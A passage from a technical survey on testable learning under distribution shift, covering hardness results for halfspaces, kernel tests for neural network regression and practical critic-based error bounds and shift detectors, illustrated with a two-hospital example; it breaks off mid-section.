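For general halfspaces and their intersections, the lower bounds hold only when $d$ is at most a constant times $\epsilon^{-1/4}$. If that constant is 1 and $d=100$, $\epsilon$ must be $10^{-8}$ or smaller. At $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, $d^{\log 1/\epsilon}$ is about $10^{37}$. The theorem therefore rules out SQ algorithms that are polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, but it doesn't apply to a hospital that would accept an error of 10%.

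For a single general halfspace, the known algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For intersections of a fixed number of general halfspaces, it matches the bound to this degree only if the intersection satisfies a non-degeneracy condition. Otherwise, the running time of the learner of Klivans and colleagues has an additional term that is exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$.

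### No assumption on the training marginal

Without a shift, halfspaces are easy to learn from error-free labels, because linear programming finds one that fits A's records in polynomial time under any distribution. But Klivans and colleagues (2026) show that if $D$ may be arbitrary, TDS learning of halfspaces to error $\epsilon$ is at least as hard as PAC learning of intersections of about $1/\epsilon$ halfspaces. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for intersections of even two halfspaces, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that none exists for intersections of polynomially many.

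The result follows from the equivalence with PQ learning and Kalai and Kanade's earlier link between PQ learning and reliable learning. A covering argument connects reliable learning to intersections. Suppose patients are eligible for a drug if they pass all of 10 risk scores. Every ineligible patient fails at least one score, so some score excludes at least 10% of the ineligible patients and no eligible ones. A reliable learner for halfspaces must do almost as well as this score, even though no single halfspace fits all the labels. We set aside the patients it excludes and run it again on the rest. Their distribution has changed, but the learner works for every distribution. After about 44 rounds, fewer than 1% of the ineligible patients remain, and we have learned the intersection. With $k$ scores, the learner must do almost as well as a halfspace that may exclude only $1/k$ of the ineligible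 patients, so an accuracy of $\epsilon$ corresponds to about $1/\epsilon$ halfspaces.

#### Why a margin doesn't help

Many learning problems become easier if no record is close to the boundary. A record's margin measures how close it is. For a homogeneous halfspace with weight vector $w$ of length 1, the margin of a record $x$ is $|w\cdot x|$ divided by the length of $x$.

Klivans and colleagues show that TDS learning of halfspaces remains hard even with a margin. They consider conjunctions, such as "fever and cough and no vaccination", which are halfspaces on yes-or-no records. Every record has a margin of at least one over a polynomial in $d$. With 100 entries coded as 0 or 1 and a constant entry added, the margin is at least about 0.016 for a conjunction of three findings and 0.0005 for a conjunction of all 100.

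Reliable learning of conjunctions would solve the long-standing problem of learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions. One of the formula's $s$ conjunctions covers at least $1/s$ of the positive patients and no negative ones, so a reliable learner can find the formula piece by piece. The reduction from PQ to TDS learning only divides patients into regions, so each patient keeps their margin. A fast TDS learner for halfspaces with a margin would therefore also give a fast algorithm for learning DNF formulas.

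This barrier depends on unproven beliefs, unlike the one for monotone functions, and it concerns only computing time. For halfspaces, the discrepancy bound from earlier needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ records. A hospital may well have that many, but it would lack an efficient way to use them, and computing the discrepancy is NP-hard in the worst case. Efficient learners, such as those for Gaussian records, therefore need their assumptions on $D$ unless they get some other help.

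### Asking for labels in advance

One such form of help is the membership query, which lets A ask for the label of any record, even one that belongs to no patient. Klivans and colleagues use these queries in a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces that makes no assumption on $D$ or $D'$. A asks all its questions before seeing any of B's records, so it can't simply ask for the labels of B's patients.

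The algorithm first adds an entry equal to 1 to every record, which turns a general halfspace into a homogeneous one. It then repeats three steps.

#### Transforming the records

An arbitrary population may have only tiny margins. Suppose the first of two measurements is usually a thousand times as large as the second, but the label depends only on the second. Most margins are then about 0.001. Multiplying the second measurement by 1,000 makes typical margins large.

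The Forster transform finds such a rescaling without knowing the true rule. It applies a matrix to the records and scales each one to length 1, so that their average squared score is nearly the same in every direction. For any weight vector $w$ of length 1, the average of $(w\cdot x)^2$ is then at least $1/(2d)$, so at least a fraction $1/(4d)$ of the records have a margin of $1/(2\sqrt d)$ or more. With $d=100$, that is at least 0.25% of the records with a margin of at least 0.05. If too many records lie in a lower-dimensional subspace for this to work, the algorithm continues inside a subspace that contains more than its proportional share of them.

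The transformation preserves the problem because a linear map turns one homogeneous halfspace into another, and changing a record's length doesn't change its label.

#### Finding the direction

To estimate $w$, A generates random Gaussian records, asks for their labels and averages $y\,x$. The learner for halfspaces under the Gaussian uses the same average, but it works only if A's patient records are Gaussian. Here the distribution of A's patients doesn't matter, because A generates the records itself.

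Let $\gamma=1/(2\sqrt d)$, and suppose the estimate $\hat w$ is within $\gamma/3$ of $w$. For a transformed record of length 1, the scores $\hat w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x$ differ by at most $\gamma/3$. The selector predicts only if $|\hat w\cdot x|\ge2\gamma/3$. An error of $\gamma/3$ can't change the sign of such a score, so every prediction is correct. Every record with margin at least $\gamma$ receives a prediction.

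#### Repeating on the rest

The algorithm removes the records it has labelled and starts again on the rest with a new transformation. Each round removes at least $1/(4d)$ of the remaining records, so after $4d\ln(2/\epsilon)$ rounds at most $\epsilon/2$ of A's sample is left. With $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 1,200 rounds.

B then passes each patient through the finished rounds in order and uses the first prediction that a selector allows. If no selector allows one, B abstains on that patient. With high probability, all the predictions B uses are correct, whatever B's population looks like. This procedure is a PQ learner, so B can turn it into a TDS learner by counting abstentions.

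#### What the queries cost

The algorithm's formula gives more than a billion queries per round when $d=100$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$. Its constants are larger than necessary, and fewer than a million queries would usually be enough for one round, but that is still far too many for doctors to answer. The method suits labels that come from software, such as an existing risk calculator that A can run on any input.

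The queries also have to be unrestricted. Klivans and colleagues point out that earlier exponential lower bounds for selectors whose predictions are always correct assume that queries come from a ball of limited size. Their algorithm avoids these bounds because it can query records of any size, including combinations of measurements that no real patient could have.

Queries don't help with every kind of certification. In 2025, Lange and Qiao showed that they give no additional power in testable agnostic learning.

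### Comparison with ordinary learning

Realizable TDS learning is harder than ordinary PAC learning. Every TDS learner also solves the PAC problem, but the converse fails for monotone functions.

Whether testable learning with distribution shift is harder than agnostic learning depends on the class. The table gives Klivans and colleagues' examples, with $\epsilon$ fixed in the last two rows.

| Class | Training marginal | Realizable TDS learning | Agnostic learning |
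|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | Uniform on the hypercube | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ | Believed to take nearly exponential time |
| Halfspaces | Gaussian | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ | $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)}$ for SQ algorithms |
| Monotone functions | Uniform on the hypercube | $2^{\Omega(d)}$ records | $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt d)}$ |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | $2^{\Omega(d)}$ records | $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt d)}$ |

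Parities are easy for a TDS learner because a few error-free labels determine many others. Multiplying two records entry by entry gives a record whose label is the product of their labels. A's records therefore determine the label of every record that we can build from them by multiplication, and we can identify these records with linear algebra. As A's sample grows, a new record can fall outside this set at most $d$ times. With $d=100$ and 1,000 labelled records, the chance that the next patient's record from A falls outside the set is therefore at most about 10% on average. B can count how many of its own patients' records fall outside the set and reject if there are too many.

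A single wrong label can spoil this calculation, which is why noise is so damaging for parities. For monotone functions, the difficulty is that an agnostic learner can ignore records that are extremely rare at A, because they hardly affect its error there, but B's whole population may consist of such records.

These comparisons hold for a fixed training marginal. Klivans and colleagues show that if a learner must work for every $D$, realizable TDS learning is computationally equivalent to reliable learning. It is therefore never harder than agnostic learning.

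## Proven tests for neural networks that predict numbers

Hospitals often want to predict a number, such as how many days a patient will stay, and not just a yes-or-no label. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient TDS learners for neural networks that do this. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

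where each of the $k$ terms is a neuron and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Common choices are the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, $\max(0,u)$. Deeper networks apply further layers of weights and activations to the results. The theorems cover every Lipschitz activation, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant $L$ times the change in the input.

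### The guarantee for squared loss

The error is now the root of the average squared difference between outcome and prediction:

$$\mathrm{rms}_{\text{test}}(h)=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[(y-h(x))^2\big]},$$

and likewise $\mathrm{rms}_{\text{train}}$ at A. The definitions of opt, $\lambda$ and completeness stay the same, with this error and with networks in place of classifiers. Soundness also keeps its form, and the bound on a returned predictor $h$ is

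$$\mathrm{rms}_{\text{test}}(h)\le\mathrm{opt}+\lambda+\epsilon .$$

If the best network is off by one day at each hospital and nothing has changed, opt is 1 and $\lambda$ is 2, so the certificate allows an error of up to three days plus $\epsilon$. A root-mean-square error of one day can also include large mistakes. A model has that error if it is exactly right for 99 patients and ten days off for the hundredth.

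### Why the outcomes need a bound

A group that makes up one in a million of B's patients can add any amount to the error in regression, whereas in classification it adds at most one in a million. Suppose all of A's patients have a measurement of 0 and a cost of 0, and one in a million of B's patients has a measurement of 1,000. The rules "cost equals the measurement" and "cost is always 0" both fit A's data perfectly. A sample of 1,000 records from B almost never contains one of the unusual patients, so the learner must nearly always accept. Whatever it predicts for them is off by at least 500 under one of the rules, which makes the error at B at least 0.5. More records don't solve the problem, because the unusual patients could be rarer and more extreme.

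A bound on the average squared cost at B is not enough, because that average is at most 1 under either rule. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead assume that all outcomes at both hospitals lie between $-M$ and $M$. They show that a bound on the average of any power above the second is also enough. For example, if the average fourth power is at most 3, cutting off outcomes at about 17 changes the error by at most 0.1. B can't check such a bound without labels, but it may know from its own rules or finances that no stay or cost exceeds some limit.

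### From networks to polynomials

Fitting a network is a non-convex problem, so gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum of the error. A polynomial's prediction is linear in its coefficients, so least squares finds the best fit in polynomial time. The learner therefore fits a polynomial that does about as well as the best network. The theorem's guarantee covers that polynomial, not a network that A trained by gradient descent.

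Sandwiching polynomials are no longer necessary. The proof uses uniform approximation, which requires a polynomial $p$ with

$$|p(x)-f(x)|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every record } x \text{ of length at most } R.$$

Like sandwiching, this approximation holds for each record separately, so it applies to whatever patients B has within that radius. It would be useless for a classifier, because where the output jumps from $-1$ to $1$, a continuous function must be off by at least 1 on one side. A Lipschitz network has no jumps, so the theorems also don't need the usual assumption that few of A's patients lie near a boundary.

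With 100 measurements, a polynomial of degree 10 has about 47 trillion coefficients. A kernel avoids writing them out. For degree $\ell$, the simplest version is

$$K(x,z)=1+(x\cdot z)+(x\cdot z)^2+\dots+(x\cdot z)^\ell .$$

This number is the inner product of two very long lists of monomials, one for $x$ and one for $z$, but computing it takes only about 100 multiplications, plus a few for the powers. By the representer theorem, a weighted sum of kernels $K(z,x)$, with one weight for each record $z$ in a sample, can fit that sample as well as any polynomial of the same size. Deeper sigmoid networks need a nested kernel, with one level for each layer of activations.

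### The kernel test

Let $G$ be the largest value of $K(x,x)$ within radius $R$, and let $Q$ be a bound on the sum of a polynomial's squared coefficients. The learner works as follows:

1. It draws $m$ labelled records from A and $m$ unlabelled ones from B, called reference records.
2. It fits $\hat p(x)=\sum_z\hat a_zK(z,x)$ to A's outcomes by least squares, where $z$ runs over A's reference records and the size of $\hat p$ is limited by $Q$.
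3. It draws $N$ fresh unlabelled records from each hospital. For each one, it computes the list $\phi(x)$ of kernel values with all $2m$ reference records.
4. It averages the matrix $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the fresh records from each hospital, which gives $\Phi$ for A and $\Phi'$ for B.
5. It finds the largest ratio $a^\top\Phi'a\,/\,a^\top\Phi a$ over all weight vectors $a$, which is a standard eigenvalue problem.
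6. It rejects if this ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon^2/(50GQ)$, or if any of B's records is longer than $R$. Otherwise it returns $\hat p$, cut off at $-M$ and $M$.

The ratio measures how much further apart two predictors can be at B than at A. Suppose a drug dose, measured from its usual value, is spread evenly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ at A and between $-1$ and $1$ at B. Two linear predictors whose dose coefficients differ by 1 are typically 0.06 apart at A and 0.58 apart at B. The ratio of the squared distances is 100, so the test rejects.

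If the two hospitals swap roles, linear predictors are closer together at B than at A, so they cause no rejection. But with $\ell=2$ the test also rejects this shift, because the average square of $1-x^2$ is 0.53 at A and 0.99 at B.

The test compares ratios because the weights can be huge even when the predictor is moderate. For example, weights of 1,000 and $-1{,}000$ on two nearly identical reference records almost cancel, but a difference of one millionth in a single entry of $\Phi$ could change the average squared distance by 1.

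Unlike the moment test for classifiers, the kernel test doesn't need to know A's distribution, because it estimates $\Phi$ from A's records. But that distribution must be hypercontractive, meaning that no low-degree polynomial gets most of its average square from a tiny group of patients. Log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution on the hypercube are hypercontractive. Without this condition, the test can reject when nothing has shifted. Suppose a measurement is 1 for one in a million patients and 0 for the rest. With 100,000 records from each of two identical hospitals, there is about a 9% chance that B's sample contains such a patient and A's doesn't. The ratio is then infinite, so the test rejects.

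The method's predictor consists of hospital A's reference records and their weights, so hospital B can't run it in this form without access to A's patient data.

### Why squared loss carries over

Let $f^*$ be the network that attains $\lambda$. By the representer theorem, some weighted sum of kernels, $p^*$, is within about $1.5\epsilon$ of $f^*$ on both hospitals' reference records. Let $a^*$ be its weights. The average squared distance between $\hat p$ and $p^*$ is

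$$(\hat a-a^*)^\top\Phi\,(\hat a-a^*)\ \text{ at A},\qquad(\hat a-a^*)^\top\Phi'(\hat a-a^*)\ \text{ at B},$$

with weights of 0 in $\hat a$ for B's reference records. Nobody knows $a^*$, but the test covers every weight vector. If it passes, the distance at B exceeds the distance at A by at most $0.3\epsilon$.

The rest of the argument follows the standard domain adaptation bound, with distances in place of disagreement rates. At A, the distance between $\hat p$ and $p^*$ is at most the sum of their errors, which is about $\mathrm{opt}+\mathrm{rms}_{\text{train}}(f^*)$. If the test passes, about the same bound holds at B, where the error of $f^*$ adds $\mathrm{rms}_{\text{test}}(f^*)$. The two errors of $f^*$ sum to $\lambda$, so the total is at most $\mathrm{opt}+\lambda+5\epsilon$, including all approximation and sampling errors.

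### Run-times

In the table, $t$ is the number of layers of weights, so a network with one hidden layer has $t=2$, and $k$ is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. The weights are bounded by constants, and the bounded records have length at most 1. "Light tails" means tails like the Gaussian's.

| Network | Bounded records | Unbounded records with light tails |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sigmoid | $\mathrm{poly}(d,M,1/\epsilon)$ | $d^{\mathrm{poly}(k\log(M/\epsilon))}$ |
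| Single ReLU | $\mathrm{poly}(d,M)\,2^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ | $d^{\mathrm{poly}(\log M/\epsilon)}$ |
| Sigmoid, $t$ layers | $\mathrm{poly}(d,M)\,2^{O((\log 1/\epsilon)^{t-1})}$ | $d^{\mathrm{poly}(k\log M\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{t-1})}$ |
| Any 1-Lipschitz activations, $t$ layers | $\mathrm{poly}(d,M)\,2^{\tilde O(k\sqrt k\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon)}$ | $d^{\mathrm{poly}(k2^{t-1}\log M/\epsilon)}$ |

For bounded records, these run-times match the best known for learning without shift. For a single ReLU, the run-time is polynomial in $d$ only if $\epsilon$ is at least of order $1/\log d$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reverse this inequality in their introduction, apparently by mistake.

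The weights matter through the degree $\ell$, because the run-time is at least exponential in it. Let $\omega$ be the greatest length of a first-layer weight vector and $W$ the sum of the absolute values of all later weights. For records in a ball of fixed size, the degree is of order

$$\omega W^{t-2}\big(t\log(W/\epsilon)\big)^{t-1}\ \text{ for sigmoids},\qquad \omega(WL)^{t-1}k\sqrt k/\epsilon\ \text{ for Lipschitz activations}.$$

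With one hidden layer of sigmoids, the degree grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so the run-time, which is exponential in the degree, is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ but still exponential in $\omega$. The next table gives the values of both formulas for $\omega=L=1$, $W=k=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, with all constants set to 1.

| Layers of weights | Degree, sigmoid formula | Degree, Lipschitz formula |
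|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 156 |
| 3 | 312 | 468 |
| 4 | 22,663 | 1,403 |

Sigmoids are Lipschitz too, so the smaller number applies to them. With four layers, the general formula is better at this $\epsilon$, and the sigmoid formula becomes better only when $\epsilon$ is much smaller.

### A small network in numbers

In one example, each record has 100 measurements, scaled so that its length is at most 1, and the network has three sigmoid neurons whose first-layer weight vectors have length 1. The absolute output weights add up to 1, the outcomes lie between $-1$ and $1$, and $\delta$ is 0.1. An excess error of 0.1 then requires $\epsilon=0.02$ in the algorithm.

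Each neuron's input $u=w_j\cdot x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, where the sigmoid is within 0.005 of the line $0.5+0.236u$. The whole network is therefore within 0.005 of a linear function, so $\ell=1$ is enough, with $G=2$ and $Q=1$. Even in this easy case, with unspecified constants set to 1, the algorithm's formulas give sample sizes of about 230 million reference records from each hospital and $5\times10^{29}$ fresh ones, too many for anyone to run the algorithm as stated.

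A simpler version, in which the analysts fit a linear function and compare two matrices of size $101\times101$, would be practical. If they accept ratios up to 1.21, distances between predictors grow by at most 10% from A to B. With 100,000 roughly Gaussian records from each hospital and no shift, sampling error alone gives a largest ratio of about 1.09, so the test would pass. But this version certifies only a linear regression, for which efficient methods under distribution shift already existed.

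The network is noticeably nonlinear only with larger weights. At $\omega=10$, approximating the sigmoid to within 0.02 takes a polynomial of degree about 10. One factor in the formula for $N$, $(4\log(4/\delta))^{4\ell+1}$, is then about $10^{48}$.

### Records without a bound

If A's records are unbounded, the kernel saves little, and the learner goes back to matching moments and fitting an explicit polynomial. The theorem requires strictly subexponential tails, meaning that in every direction the share of patients beyond distance $u$ is at most $e^{-Cu^{1+\gamma}}$ for some $\gamma>0$. The Gaussian satisfies this with $\gamma=1$, and populations with several clusters also qualify, but exactly exponential tails don't.

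The polynomial is accurate only within radius $R$ and may be far off outside it. Matched moments limit how many of B's patients are outside. If the moments match the Gaussian's up to degree 4, at most 0.5% of patients are more than 5 from the centre in a given direction. If they match up to degree 10, the limit is 0.01%. The learner also cuts off its predictions at $-M$ and $M$. With $M=1$, patients outside the radius then add at most about 0.14 to the error for degree 4 and 0.02 for degree 10. But with 100 measurements per patient, degree 10 requires comparing 47 trillion averages.

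At A, the fit uses polynomials without a cut-off, so outside the radius they must grow more slowly than the tails decay. This works if the degree grows almost linearly with $R$. Deep sigmoid networks meet this condition because every sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so only the first layer's inputs grow with $R$.

The exponent of $d$ is the degree's dependence on weights, depth and $\epsilon$, multiplied by $k\log M$ and raised to a power of order $1/\gamma$. For a single ReLU this gives $d^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\epsilon)}$. This result was new even without shift, because earlier results of this kind required Gaussian records. SQ algorithms need time of the same form to reach an error of $\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$ under the Gaussian. As with halfspaces, that lower bound doesn't automatically apply to TDS learning with the benchmark $\mathrm{opt}+\lambda+\epsilon$.

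### Experiments and later work

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how often the kernel test would accept real data at a realistic sample size.

Stavropoulos's 2026 work on multiaccuracy concerns only classification, as does the work that year by Klivans and colleagues on the equivalence of TDS and PQ learning and by Chandrasekaran and colleagues on iterative Chow filtering. No extension of the regression theorems seems to have been published, so $\mathrm{opt}+\lambda+\epsilon$ remains the best proven guarantee for these networks.

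## Checking trained deep networks in practice

Suppose hospital A has trained a deep network to recognise tumours in images of lymph-node tissue, and hospital B has thousands of unlabelled images from its own scanner. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that users of large pre-trained models need fast tests, but the proven tests don't cover this case. The practical methods closest to those tests train a second classifier to disagree with the first. These methods work with any network, but their guarantees depend on an assumption that B can't check without labels.

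### Why the proven tests don't apply

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, which form about 11 billion monomials of degree 2. These take up 91 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and a moment test would have to average all of them over B's images.

The computation becomes manageable if B uses the network's features, the values the network computes just before its final layer. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features, which give about 2.1 million monomials of degree 2. The Chow test works for any classifier $\hat f$, including a network. But its proof requires a training marginal with known moments and a concept class with low-degree sandwiching polynomials. There is no reason to expect a trained network's features to follow a distribution that the theorems cover. Even if the features were Gaussian and the true rule were a halfspace in them,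 the known polynomials would have a degree of about 100 at $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The kernel test for regression doesn't help either, because it certifies a fitted polynomial rather than A's network.

### Bounding the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace the test of localized discrepancy with a search. They keep A's network $\hat f$ fixed and train a critic $h$, a second classifier that should agree with $\hat f$ on A's images and disagree with it on B's. The disagreement discrepancy measures how well the critic does this:

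$$\Delta(\hat f,h)=\Pr_{D'}[\hat f(x)\ne h(x)]-\Pr_D[\hat f(x)\ne h(x)].$$

The localized discrepancy is the largest value of $\Delta(\hat f,h)$ over all critics $h$ in the neighbourhood, so any one of these critics gives a lower bound on it.

If one rule $f^*$ labels the images at both hospitals without error, the error of $\hat f$ is its disagreement with $f^*$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(\hat f)=\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(\hat f)+\Delta(\hat f,f^*).$$

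Nobody knows $f^*$. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic they find has at least as large a discrepancy as $f^*$. With $n$ images from A and $n'$ from B, the following bound then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(\hat f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{train}}(\hat f)+\hat\Delta(\hat f,h)+\sqrt{\frac{(n+4n')\ln(1/\delta)}{2nn'}} .$$

The hats mark values measured on held-out images. The procedure has four steps:

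1. Both hospitals set aside images that play no part in training.
2. The analysts train a linear critic on the network's features, or on its logits, which are the scores that the network gives to the classes.
3. They repeat this with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on the held-out images.
4. They add the network's error at A, the critic's discrepancy and the allowance for sampling error.

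Suppose the network misclassifies 5% of A's images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of A's images and 20% of B's. With 10,000 images from each hospital and $\delta=0.01$, the sampling allowance is 3.4 percentage points, so the bound is $5+(20-2)+3.4=26.4\%$. Small samples make the bound much looser. Some of the shifts Rosenfeld and Garg studied had only 68 test images, so the allowance alone was at least 18 points.

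The argument for the assumption is that the analysts train the critic to make A's network look bad, whereas the true rule isn't chosen for that purpose. The true rule need not be linear in the features, as long as some linear critic disagrees with the network at least as much as the true rule does. But Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. The theorem accounts for the sampling error, but only experience with other shifts can show how often the assumption holds.

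### When the critic finds no disagreement

If a critic reaches a high discrepancy, B knows that some rule fits A's images almost as well as the network does but disagrees with it on many of B's. A low discrepancy may mean that no such rule exists, or that the critic's training missed it.

In the example, suppose the analysts stop training the critic too early and it disagrees with the network on only 6% of B's images. The bound falls from 26.4% to 12.4%. If the network's true error at B is 20%, the 12.4% bound is false. Poor training of the critic thus makes the network look safer, even though the network itself has not changed. The Chow test avoids this problem because its averages limit the disagreement with every classifier in the class at once.

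#### Features that hide the shift

Domain-adversarial training methods, such as DANN and CDAN, use B's unlabelled images to make the network's features look the same at both hospitals. They penalise features from which a classifier could tell the two hospitals' images apart. A good critic would provide such a classifier, because guessing "B" wherever the critic and the network disagree, and "A" elsewhere, is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$ on an equal mixture of images. The training therefore also prevents critics from succeeding, even if the network is often wrong at B. When critics took the logits as input, Rosenfeld and Garg's bound held for only 75% of the shifts with such networks, although $\delta$ was 0.01.

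Restricting the critic too much has a similar effect. When Rosenfeld and Garg let the critic use fewer and fewer combinations of the features, the bounds became smaller and eventually false. The restricted critics also took much longer to train to agree with the network on A's images, so slow training is a sign that the critic may be too restricted.

#### Losses that reward the wrong critic

Gradient descent can't maximise a count of disagreements, because the count doesn't respond to small changes in the critic, so the analysts minimise a smooth loss instead. For two classes, they can reverse the network's labels on B's images and train the critic on those. For more classes, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that two losses already in use can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data.

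Suppose there are ten classes and one kind of image is half as common at A as at B. If the critic disagrees with the network on these images, the discrepancy rises, because this adds twice as much disagreement at B as at A. One of the two losses rewards the critic for spreading its probability evenly over the nine classes the network did not choose. If agreement at A and disagreement at B have equal weight, the best critic under this loss gives the network's class a probability of 1/3 and each other class 2/27, or about 7%. The network's class is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with the network.

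With ten classes, this loss fails for images that are between 11% and 100% as common at A as at B. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss fails for images that are between 56% and 100% as common. A classifier with two classes, such as tumour or no tumour, doesn't have this problem.

Marchant and colleagues propose the loss $-\log(1-p)$ on B's images, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to the network's class. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, it reached a larger discrepancy than the other loss they tested. When $\delta$ was small, the bounds from both losses were still false more often than $\delta$ allows. In a harder test, they slightly altered some of B's images to make the bound fall as far as possible below the true error. With half of the images altered, the new loss always reached a larger discrepancy than the other two losses compared.

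They also state that minimising the new loss always maximises the discrepancy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough critic. This claim seems to need correcting if the critic predicts its most probable class. In the example with ten classes, the new loss also leads to $p=1/3$, but it does not determine how the critic divides the remaining 2/3 among the other nine. The critic disagrees with the network if it gives the whole 2/3 to one class, but agrees again if it divides it evenly. The analysts can avoid this problem by counting a disagreement whenever $p$ is below 1/2.

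### A test for small batches

If B has only 10 or 20 images, it can't afford to set any aside. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed a test called Detectron for this situation. It is a practical version of the algorithm with which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning. With $n$ records from B, it works as follows:

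1. Train a critic to predict A's labels correctly and to disagree with $\hat f$ on B's records. Each of B's records has weight $1/(n+1)$, so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than getting one more of A's labels right.
2. Remove the records on which the critic disagrees and train another critic on the rest. Continue for up to five critics, and note the share of records removed.
3. Repeat both steps 100 times with $n$ unseen records from A in place of B's.
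4. Raise an alarm if the share for B is higher than in 95% of the runs for A.

Measuring disagreement on the records the critics trained on overstates it, but this affects both hospitals' records, and the comparison in step 4 accounts for it. A variant of Detectron compares the combined uncertainty of the critics and the network instead of how often they disagree.

The table shows how often the tests raised an alarm on shifted data, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, the heart-disease records come from health systems in different countries, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs in the style of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. "Best alternative" is whichever of seven other methods did best in each case.

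| Data | Records | Detectron, uncertainty variant | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 92% | 74% |

Detectron's lead is much larger with 10 records than with 50 on the tissue images and the heart-disease records, but on CIFAR-10.1 it is larger with 50. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron because the test needs little tuning and does best with fewer than 100 records. Marchant and colleagues improved Detectron with their loss on a five-class version of the heart-disease data, where the probability that a shifted batch of 10 records scores higher than an unshifted one rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

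Detectron's 5% threshold limits false alarms when nothing has shifted, which corresponds to completeness. The test has no counterpart to soundness, because no theorem limits how often it misses a harmful shift. With ten heart-disease records, it missed the shift more than half the time. The original models lost accuracy under all three shifts, so the table doesn't show how often Detectron raises an alarm when a shift is harmless.

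The test also depends on how long the critics train. A large network can eventually learn to disagree with the model on any small batch, so 100% of records are removed for both hospitals and the test can't distinguish them. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training when a critic's accuracy on A's validation data falls by more than 5%. They also warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if the model class is too simple. For example, if all critics are age thresholds and A's data place the threshold near 65, no critic that fits A's data can contradict the model on patients over 80, even if the true rule does.

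### Other ways to monitor a network

#### General shift detectors

Several alternatives in the table test only whether the two distributions differ. One trains a classifier to tell A's records from B's, and another compares the distributions of the network's outputs. If B's scanner gives every image a slight tint, the classifier can tell the hospitals apart perfectly, even if the network handles tinted images well. More data makes this problem worse, because the classifier can then detect smaller differences.

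Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers often monitor such differences because labels arrive late, although the differences correlate only weakly with losses in performance. They also show why the cause of a shift matters, using a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, on new data without labels. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. Another, optimal transport, matches new records to old ones and assumes that the labels carry over.

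| What changed | Error if we assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A software fault set half of the users' activity to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for only one cause, and when both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming no change. Importance weighting fails after the software fault because many users whose recorded activity is zero are active and unlikely to cancel. The fault changes how recorded data relate to labels, and no test on unlabelled records can rule out such a change. Leest and colleagues instead monitor the software that produces the records and reproduce its faults in old data with known labels. If B's system records missing blood tests as 0, the analysts can make the same change in A's labelled records and measure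 the model's error.

#### Confidence scores

A network usually gives each prediction a probability, called its confidence, and several methods estimate accuracy from these probabilities. The simplest takes the average confidence on B's images as the estimate. Average thresholded confidence instead sets a threshold using A's held-out images. If the network is right for 90% of them, the threshold is the confidence that 90% of them exceed. The estimated accuracy at B is the share of B's images above that threshold.

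These methods fail when the network is confident and wrong. A risk score makes its most confident predictions for patients far from the boundary, including kinds of patient that A has never seen. Rosenfeld and Garg found that such estimates of accuracy were fairly close on average but usually too optimistic, and got worse as the network's true accuracy fell.

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) repeated the comparison on most of the same image datasets and one text dataset. They also changed how the critic is trained. When a kind of image is common at both hospitals, the original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree on it, which can make the critic needlessly pessimistic. Mishra and Liu train a classifier to tell the hospitals apart and reduce the reward for disagreeing on images at B that could equally have come from A. Their bound assumes that, where the two populations overlap,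 the network's errors contribute no more to its error rate at B than at A.

In the table, the average gap is the distance between predicted and true accuracy. A prediction is safe if the true accuracy is at least as high as predicted. The last column is for networks with domain-adversarial training, and the other two are for the rest.

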